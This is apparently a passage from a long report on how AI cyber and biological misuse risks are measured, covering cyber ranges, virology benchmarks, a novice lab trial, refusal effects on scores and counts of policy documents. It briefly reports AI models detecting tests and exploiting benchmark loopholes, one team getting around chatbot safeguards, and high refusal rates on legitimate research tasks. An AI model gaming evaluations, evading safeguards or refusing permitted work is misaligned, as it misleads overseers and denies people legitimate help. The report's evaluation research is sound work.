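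Both Astra models still took control of the research area in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

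Twelve successes out of twelve is a strong result even for such a small sample. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing it. But all twelve runs were on the same network, and the network had an unintended mistake. A badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI therefore knows that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network, and knows much less about how it would do against a different one. (Real networks have badly configured routers too, so the mistake made the test easier without making it unrealistic.)

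AISI has only tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far. On CyScenarioBench, another set of long, multi-stage attacks, Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and the newer Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59% for that model. Mythos Preview, whose announcement did much to raise concern about AI hacking, was therefore well behind the leaders within months.

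Zero Energy is also relevant to whether officials respond to danger or to publicity. AISI, which is part of the British government, tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, more than two weeks before it published anything. The NCSC's public warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came in December, around when the results were published. This timing fits the view that publicity prompts action, but the two organisations may just have coordinated their announcements, and the NCSC could have warned important companies privately before then.

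### Finding flaws and using them

An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Finding flaws is harder to measure than exploiting them, because nobody knows how many a real program contains. If a model finds ten flaws in a web browser, it might have found nearly all of them or hardly any. In DARPA's competition, the organisers planted the flaws and knew the total, so they could calculate that AI found 77% of them.

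Epoch AI looked at both abilities when it asked whether Mythos was overhyped. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at results for the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because they used nearly saturated benchmarks.

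The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and the total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. But Anthropic gave those organisations up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

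Mythos Preview was much less useful to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library. They had reportedly used several AI tools already, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers.

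Curl's code was already unusually clean, so it is probably a poor guide to what Mythos would find in ordinary software. But the curl case suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws more likely lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Those improvements could matter a lot, since people have to check the results.

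In FrontierCyber, a later test, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. The difficulty labels, which Irregular assigned by predicting how hard each challenge would be, do not help much in interpreting these results. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "easy" challenges, 30% of the "medium" ones and 39% of the "hard" ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. The predictions seem to have been rather poor below the top level, "elite", where neither model solved any challenges.

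Even a working exploit may not be enough for an attack. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular says that the model had no success against fully hardened targets, which have all their protections in place. This is consistent with AISI's result, because even a well-protected network has many connections and settings that somebody can get wrong, more than a single well-protected product has.

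### What a high score leaves out

Zero Energy had automated security software but no security team or AI system to respond to suspicious activity, which is probably the test's most important omission. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a company that noticed the intruder in the third hour could have disconnected the affected machines before the attack finished. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in a simulation.

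The newest models have improved least at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short tests of this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra scored 100% on attacking networks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. A cyber range without active defenders mostly measures the skills that have been improving, so its results may exaggerate how much more dangerous the models have become.

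The choice of target also matters. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own premises, while most organisations use cloud services and have years of old equipment, forgotten accounts and careless users. It's hard to tell whether these differences make real companies easier or harder to attack, because cloud providers may have better security but each forgotten account is another possible way in.

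AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. Zero Energy tests autonomous ability. It doesn't estimate uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker, who might get further by steering the AI or might have managed without it.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. AISI says that larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Loopholes can also inflate a score. On CyberGym, where models must crash programs using 1,507 known flaws, Epoch AI suspects that models sometimes cause the crash through a different flaw and still get the point.

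A broader criticism is that even a perfect test of ability wouldn't measure risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard but gives only partial information about frequency, because it doesn't measure whether attackers would want to use the ability. That depends on whether AI saves them money, lets them attack more targets, reduces the skill they need or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who the attackers are and whether AI lets them do anything new.

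One of their examples is phishing. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing that year. Another group recorded a sudden drop in phishing after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Writing the emails may never have been the difficult part. If so, tests of how well AI writes them would provide little information about future attacks.

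Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worry that researchers study some threats because those threats are interesting. A 2013 paper that helped start research on fooling AI systems with slightly altered images has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used the most studied methods to cause harm in real systems. If the same were true of AI hacking, high test scores would draw attention to a danger that hardly existed outside the laboratory.

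### What later attacks have settled

By late 2026, attackers had clearly adopted AI hacking, for several of the reasons on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's list, including the lower costs and greater scale that the NCSC described. According to Martin, Artex, the AI attack package that the NCSC singled out, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. Some attackers, including the group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, had also used AI to make their malware harder to detect, though Irregular's results suggest that AI is still relatively weak at this.

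In May, early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 reported that people still had to direct the models and check their work (Axios, *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). But the Astra models had no human help on Zero Energy, and several of the real attackers in Anthropic's September report let AI agents work for hours with little supervision. Attacks no longer require human guidance, though it may still make them more effective.

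The evidence about consequences is less clear. By early November, attacks had not risen in step with the record number of software fixes, and the "marked rise" the NCSC reported later that month involved familiar weaknesses. Organisations that had neglected basic security were in the most danger.

The criticism therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Many of the hardest benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit difficult flaws in well-tested software, while attackers seem to have gained more from doing ordinary things cheaply and often. A cyber range is closer to what attackers do because it tests whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. But the $168 might be the most useful figure for predicting this kind of attack, since it could help estimate how many targets an attacker could afford to try.

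It may also be too early to judge the predictions about new flaws. Developers restricted access to the strongest models, and the NCSC says attackers often use cheap open-weight ones. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and the gap later narrowed. If a similar delay applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between October 2026 and February 2027. The delay could be longer, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. The lack of a wave of attacks on new flaws by early November is therefore only weak evidence that the abilities were exaggerated.

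## Controlled tests of biological ability

A capture-the-flag test of hacking ability can be run to completion because the tester owns the target machine and can wipe it afterwards. A complete biological test would end with a working pathogen or a sick person, so it would create the weapon it was supposed to study. It could also be illegal, and even a laboratory with permission couldn't show that a new pathogen spreads among people without exposing some of them to it.

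Testers therefore stop before causing harm, though some tests come closer to it than others. From furthest to closest, the tests are knowledge questions, troubleshooting questions, planning exercises, and safe laboratory work by novices.

### Questions on paper

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a typical set of knowledge questions, and its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biological tests of eight AI companies and found that question sets like this were the most common kind. Models mostly scored below human experts on these sets in early 2023, but by June 2025 they scored close to the maximum on most of them.

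Ho and Berg thought many of the WMDP questions read like a science quiz, possibly because its designers wanted to help models "unlearn" dangerous facts more than to measure practical skill. They also pointed out that a model that fails such a test probably can't help an attacker much, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. The test therefore loses most of its use once every new model passes.

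SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is harder. Its questions are about fixing problems in complicated virology procedures, and often include images. Its writers tried to choose practical problems whose answers aren't on the internet, and left out overtly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts. SecureBio later tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

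The experts' score of 22.1% is a bit odd, because they do virology for a living. It must be possible to do the work while getting nearly four in five of the questions wrong. In a laboratory they can look at the cells, ask a colleague or try again next week. The model's lead over them is real, and it suggests that a lot of supposedly unwritten know-how is available from a chatbot, but it doesn't show how much more a person could get done with the model's help.

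### Planning exercises

Planning exercises add human participants to the test. In the best-known early example, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams at RAND played the attacker and wrote a plan, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that there were 15 teams of three.

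Judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. Plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). One of the two chatbots was associated with a gain of 0.12 points and the other with a loss of 0.56. The highest-scoring team focused on getting around the chatbot's safeguards, but this is only one team's result.

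Walsh argued at the time that nobody should treat the result as conclusive, and it is now mostly out of date because the models dated from 2023. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several newer trials, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet.

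Anthropic calls this an important update to the RAND result. It probably is, but two things changed at once: the models were better and their safeguards were off. In 2026 Anthropic ran another planning trial, this time testing Mythos Preview with PhD biologists. They averaged 64% of the available points with the model and 37% without it, though even the best plan wasn't fully viable.

These scores are hard for outsiders to interpret. In the Opus 4 trial, the internet group's baseline was 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that. Ho and Berg noticed that this comes to 125%. Such a threshold could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the scale or the grading rubric.

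### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps people do physical laboratory work, on a larger scale than any earlier study. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

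The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless stand-in virus, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

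The main outcome was finishing the middle three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of finishing by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% to finish with it, but more people failed than they expected. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%, a new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

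The smaller outcomes are more informative, and they mostly favour AI:

- **Growing cells.** 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group got there about six days sooner.
- **Partial progress.** Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- **All tasks together.** A statistical model fitted after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

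The models available at the time seem to have helped modestly. The interval makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for people like these using AI as they did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A trial like this can't easily separate a model's ability from its users' skill at using it.

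### Why the novices failed, and whether they still would

The trial could be read as showing that chatbots can't supply hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this reading against the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The task begins with a choice that someone can make entirely on a computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the bench work seemed to have stopped the rest.

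But many of the 56 had requested several materials at once, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. Much of the failure therefore came before the bench work, and the chats showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

The 41% figure probably overestimates what everyone could do at the bench, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. The finding still matters because wrong advice is easier to fix than poor lab technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

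Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for two very different things. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a completely new failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

The trial supports them in part. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. In an earlier Anthropic pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic tasks, with or without Claude. But about 94% of the novices in the Active Site trial didn't finish the core sequence in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Someone with more time and a stronger motive might do better, but they would have to find such a laboratory.

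The age of the models is a bigger problem. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, companies had replaced most of these models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as something for the future. The best evidence on how chatbots affect novices' laboratory work therefore comes from models more than a year old.

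METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that had a researcher on the trial, explains why this keeps happening. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. For the same money, AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest cyber range about 11,000 times, at the median cost of $168 per run. Still, finding people who can organise a trial is harder than finding the money. METR estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million to make and another set of biology questions $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive. METR would like a trial about every six months, with question sets used to test the models released in between.

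A simulation would be faster. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated laboratory, where the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. Unlike a cyber range, which runs real software, such a test is only as realistic as its simulated cells. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result.

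### A single score, and what refusals do to it

SecureBio combines several biological benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. It uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates model ability and test difficulty together so that models given different tests can be compared on one scale. The index is the closest thing biology has to an indicator that officials can follow over time, and it has been rising.

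Some newer models nevertheless score lower than older ones from the same company. SecureBio explains that the companies have added safeguards that refuse risky biology questions, and that the index can count a refusal against the model. Suppose an older model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 40 right, while its successor refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. The score falls from 40% to 36%, even though the newer model was right on 60% of the questions it answered. Without the refusals, it would have scored between 36% and 76%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right.

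Refusals may not reflect much about the model itself. Wintermute (2026) and 15 co-authors gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones with a hidden hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, depending on the model and the software around it. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which acted before the model began reasoning about the task. A company could therefore lower its score by adjusting a filter, without changing the model.

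The score with refusals is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer can get, while the score without them matters if someone gets around the safeguards or an open-weight model reaches the same level. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous questions, and open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in ability. An official who saw only the score with refusals might think a danger had shrunk when it had grown.

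### From scores to risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. His *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) reviews hundreds of papers, mostly to establish what biological evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers question sets and human trials. It also covers DNA screening and the companies' own safety policies, because a score means little unless the reader knows what other obstacles an attacker faces.

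Two trials from February 2026 give a rough measure of part of this gap. Turner's March 2026 article *From Protocol to Pipette* calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to study the subject empirically. One is the Active Site trial. In the other, novices did eight sets of biological tasks on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the difference between the two trials' results that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

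This seems right, although accuracy on questions and success at the bench measure different things, so the 4.16 shouldn't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.4. It is also less comforting than it sounds, because help with an earlier step still matters when the last step is hard. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an attempt needs a digital step that 10% of novices get right and a bench step that 5% get right. If the two are independent, which the real steps surely are not, 0.5% of novices succeed at both. If AI raises the first figure to 40% and does nothing for the second, 2% succeed, which is four times as many.

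None of these tests covers every step an attacker would have to take. Hong and colleagues left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and had participants do the tasks separately rather than as one project. Ho and Berg warn that laboratory trials could overstate or understate what an attacker could do. Providing the equipment makes the work easier than it would be for an attacker, but eight weeks is short, and a paid volunteer may give up sooner than a fanatic. METR notes that the trial tested only novices. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts would be much harder, and most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers.

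### Results that stay secret

Biological tests also become less visible when developers withhold findings. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to elicit dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. In the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI says that publishing specific findings "could itself pose a safety risk". It did publish the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

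The experts' verdict is reassuring and may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The experts presumably had good reasons, but OpenAI can't publish them. Cyber testers also keep unfixed software flaws secret to avoid helping attackers, but they can usually publish once the maker has released a fix. There is no similar point at which a dangerous biological idea becomes safe to describe.

Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary but doubt that this explains everything the companies leave out. The range of possible scores on a test, for example, would not help a terrorist. They note that a company may have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means extra work and delay. They trust outside testers such as AISI and SecureBio more, though outsiders often don't get the newest models before release.

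Governments withhold information as well. Anthropic says in a system card quoted by Transformer that, partly because of restrictions on access to information, it has "a limited understanding of the threat actors" and of how a model's abilities translate into risk. The company knows what its model can do and some officials know what real attackers are trying to do, but a risk estimate needs both, and the public has less information than either group. Restrictions on AI can also hinder people studying the subject. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in his review, but he got refusals from nearly every model and ended up rereading it himself.

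### Cyber and biological tests compared

| | Cyber range | Biology questions | Laboratory trial with novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Real software on a test network | Text and images | Real cells and DNA, harmless stand-ins |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the attack worked | An answer key, with experts for comparison | Measured samples, compared between two groups |
| Cost | Median of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra | About $0.4 million to create the VCT, then easy to repeat | $1.9 million and more than a year |
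| Legality | Legal on machines the tester may attack | Legal | Legal with safe materials; the real version generally isn't |
| What testers can publish | Most results, and flaws after a fix | Scores, but not always the questions | Design and results, with a review of the risks first |
| Steps left before harm | Choosing a real target and getting past its defenders | Nearly all the physical work | Getting materials and a laboratory, joining the steps, making something dangerous and using it |

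The comparison supports the claim's first link, that cyber misuse is easier to observe. The difference lies in the kind of test rather than the amount of data, since the VCT result was available in the spring of 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Biology has no published test in which success resembles real misuse. An official who sees a model take over AISI's range can tell that the attack worked, and has only to ask whether a real company would have stopped it. But officials need an expert to explain what it means for a model to beat every virologist on the VCT, and experts disagree about how to interpret that result.

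The Active Site trial, however, complicates the wider claim about attention. It was the most realistic biological test published by then, and it came out two months before the Mythos announcement. Its main result was that AI made no significant difference. METR says the trial surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Officials who turned their attention to hacking that spring may have done so partly because the evidence they could see about biology was fairly reassuring, though it came from models that were already out of date.

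## Counts of laws, policies and company frameworks

Whether cyber misuse overtook biological misuse on the policy agenda depends on what one counts. White House staffing and the June 2026 executive order both suggest that it did, but those are two examples from one government, and someone arguing the opposite could pick two others. Researchers can avoid relying on hand-picked examples by collecting hundreds of documents and counting how many deal with each risk.

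### How a document count works

Researchers who count laws and policies start with a corpus, the set of documents they will go through. The main one for AI policy is AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations and standards run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that screeners accept only documents that directly and substantively address AI, so they exclude a bill that mentions AI just once, in its opening findings.

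Researchers then need a list of risks and a rule for deciding when a document covers one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which worked with CSET, uses a list of 24 risks. For each risk, a document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly, and 3 if it sets out clear measures against it, usually in a paragraph or more.

To save time, the MIT and Georgetown researchers had a language model classify the documents. In the pilot, according to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covered more than 1,000.

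Six documents is a small test for a rare topic. Suppose 34 documents in a corpus of 684 discuss biological misuse, and the model finds them all but also wrongly adds 3% of the other 650. The count would be about 54, with more than a third of those being mistakes. Yet a check on six documents that don't discuss biology would have an 83% chance of finding no such error. The MIT researchers found that the model tends to wrongly mark topics as covered when a document uses a lot of governance language. They advise treating the scores as a guide to broad patterns, and a fuller validation study was still under way when they published the current map.

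Human readers also disagree about how to tag documents. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Overall agreement was 0.83, but it was as low as 0.43 for individual tags, which is too low to trust a small year-to-year change in a tag's count.

In the MIT results, the five most covered risks were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable AI, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Neither AI-assisted hacking nor weapons development was among them, so most AI policy documents seem to be mainly about other risks.

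### One category for hacking and weapons

The MIT list puts cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm into a single category, so it cannot be used to compare cyber with biology. If 30 documents about biological weapons and 10 about hacking appeared in one year, and the numbers were reversed two years later, the merged count would be 40 both times. The category also includes documents about autonomous weapons, so a rise in the total might have nothing to do with either risk.

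The most detailed study of American documents has the same problem. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, analysed 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They list 112 of these (16%) under cyberattacks and weapons, and 48 of the 112 have good coverage.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the appendix swaps the definitions of this category and the one for fraud and scams. The number of documents covering cyberattacks and weapons is 112 if the labels are right and 160 if the definitions are right. Weak evidence favours 160, since only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention the finance sector, which would be a bit odd if they were about fraud.

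Hung and colleagues also found 332 documents, nearly half the corpus, that mention security vulnerabilities and attacks. This category covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model, so the count is not good evidence that AI cyber misuse gets more policy attention than AI biological misuse. A law requiring a hospital to protect its AI software would count, even if nobody had used AI to attack anything.

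Both datasets also predate the part of the shift that people talk about most, so they could not have recorded it even with perfect categories. Hung and colleagues' corpus stops in January 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative based its current map on a copy of AGORA from 23 March. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Trump signed the cyber-focused order in June.

### Attention compared with expert ratings

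Hung and colleagues also asked whether documents concentrate on the parts of the economy that experts consider most vulnerable. They used a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each of the 24 risks, from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1)/4 − (documents mentioning both the risk and the sector)/(documents mentioning the risk)

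For fraud, finance got the highest rating of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. If the labels were swapped, this gap comes from the wrong documents. To get one score for a sector, Hung and colleagues squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so that a few large gaps would count for more than many small ones.

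Finance and health care had the largest gaps once the depth of coverage was included. Public administration appears in 392 documents, although experts thought it less vulnerable than most sectors. Federal attention doesn't seem to follow expert judgement very closely, which weakly supports the view that something other than danger drives it.

Comparing a rating with a share of documents is only mildly helpful because they are different kinds of quantity. Hung and colleagues say the gaps should be read only as a ranking of sectors. Banks and hospitals also face many general rules that AGORA leaves out. Because the comparison is between sectors, a large gap for health care is not evidence of whether biological weapons get too little attention compared with hacking.

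### Other ways of sorting the documents

AGORA has its own set of 77 tags, which people assign. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, tags for harms describe consequences, such as injury or financial loss, and tags for risk factors describe properties of an AI system, such as bias or poor security. Neither group is organised around what a criminal might use AI to do. A rule against AI-designed pathogens and a rule about faulty medical devices could both get the tag for harm to physical health, so counting tags would be at best an indirect way to compare rules on cyber misuse with rules on biological misuse.

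Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) use still broader groups in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They score AI policies on five goals, two of which are "national security" and "safety & security". Hacking and biological weapons could each belong to either.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. The average for "Security & Conflict" was 0.73, where 1 means a document mentions a risk without doing anything about it. These are one person's scores, and the published averages don't separate cyber from biology. Franklin thinks attention goes to risks that institutions already have the tools to handle, however large or small those risks are. This fits Kingdon's view that having a solution ready helps an issue get attention, as governments did for hacking.

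### What a separate count would need

None of these studies counts cyber and biological misuse separately over time. A proper test would track each one in hearings, bills, budgets, testing staff and press coverage, since the trends could differ. For example, the White House's loss of biosecurity staff shows a decline for biology in one office, but showing that cyber overtook it there would also require knowing how many people worked on AI hacking.

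Bills would be the easiest place to start. AGORA publishes the full text of its documents with their dates and legal status, so a researcher could record whether each one addresses AI-assisted hacking and whether it addresses AI-assisted biological weapons. Documents that address both should count for both. Human readers could then check a few hundred of the results.

The yearly counts might be too small to show a real change. The 684 federal documents average roughly 114 a year. If a tenth of them discuss biological misuse, that is about 11 a year, and a fall to 8 could easily be due to chance.

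The researcher would also have to decide what counts as one document. AGORA splits large laws into their AI-related parts, so a single annual defence act can become dozens of entries. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 "laws" enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and most of them are parts of defence acts. A bill that never gets a vote counts as much as an executive order. AGORA would also leave out a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders if it never mentioned AI, even though such a law could do more about biological misuse than a dozen AI strategies.

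The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from news articles, so, like the AI Incident Database, it mostly misses attempts that harmed nobody. A rise in cyber incidents in a count like this may reflect more attacks or more interest from journalists. Using the count to test whether visibility drives attention would also be partly circular, because a case has to be visible to be included.

Policy advice can show the same bias. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led forum, draws on statistics of publicly recorded incidents, tests and expert opinion. It lists crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, largely because they have already caused harm. Catastrophic risks, which include the spread of dangerous capabilities, get "forward-looking assessment". This division may be sensible, but it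 makes a danger with few recorded incidents less likely to be called pressing.

### The main documents from 2023 to 2026

Without a good count, the best available evidence is what the most important documents require. The table includes federal, Californian and international documents. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain. The European code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

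| Date | Document | On cyber misuse | On biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Developers must report on models that could enable powerful cyberattacks; agencies study the risk to critical infrastructure | The same reporting for models that could help with biological weapons; a study of biological risk; screening of DNA orders for federally funded research |
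| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Cybersecurity is an area of particular concern | So is biotechnology |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Cyber offence is one of four risks that companies must always assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are another |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Tests of frontier models for cyber risk; a new centre for sharing AI security threats | Tests for weapons risk; stricter DNA screening for federally funded institutions |
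| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 | Covers catastrophic cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Covers catastrophes in which a model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| Early 2026 | Cotton and Klobuchar's Senate bill (proposed) | Outside its subject | Would require companies to screen DNA orders |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Advanced cyber capabilities determine which frontier models it covers; funding, hiring and leading roles for cyber agencies | Plays no part in that test |

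Through 2025, nearly all the major documents covered both cyber and biological misuse. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the provisions on both, and the Action Plan six months later included both again. These documents give little evidence that biological misuse was losing policy attention.

If anything, California's law treats biological misuse more broadly than cyber misuse. It covers a model that gives a person expert help with a weapon, if the resulting harm exceeds 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The cyber provision applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a person directed every step, so that provision might not cover them, however much damage they did.

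The June 2026 order is the clear exception. In these documents, cyber overtook biology late and only in the American executive branch. That is a narrower change than a general shift "after 2024", though a presidential order probably matters more to AI companies than most of the documents in AGORA. Congress was considering DNA screening that same year, so it wasn't ignoring biology.

### Company frameworks

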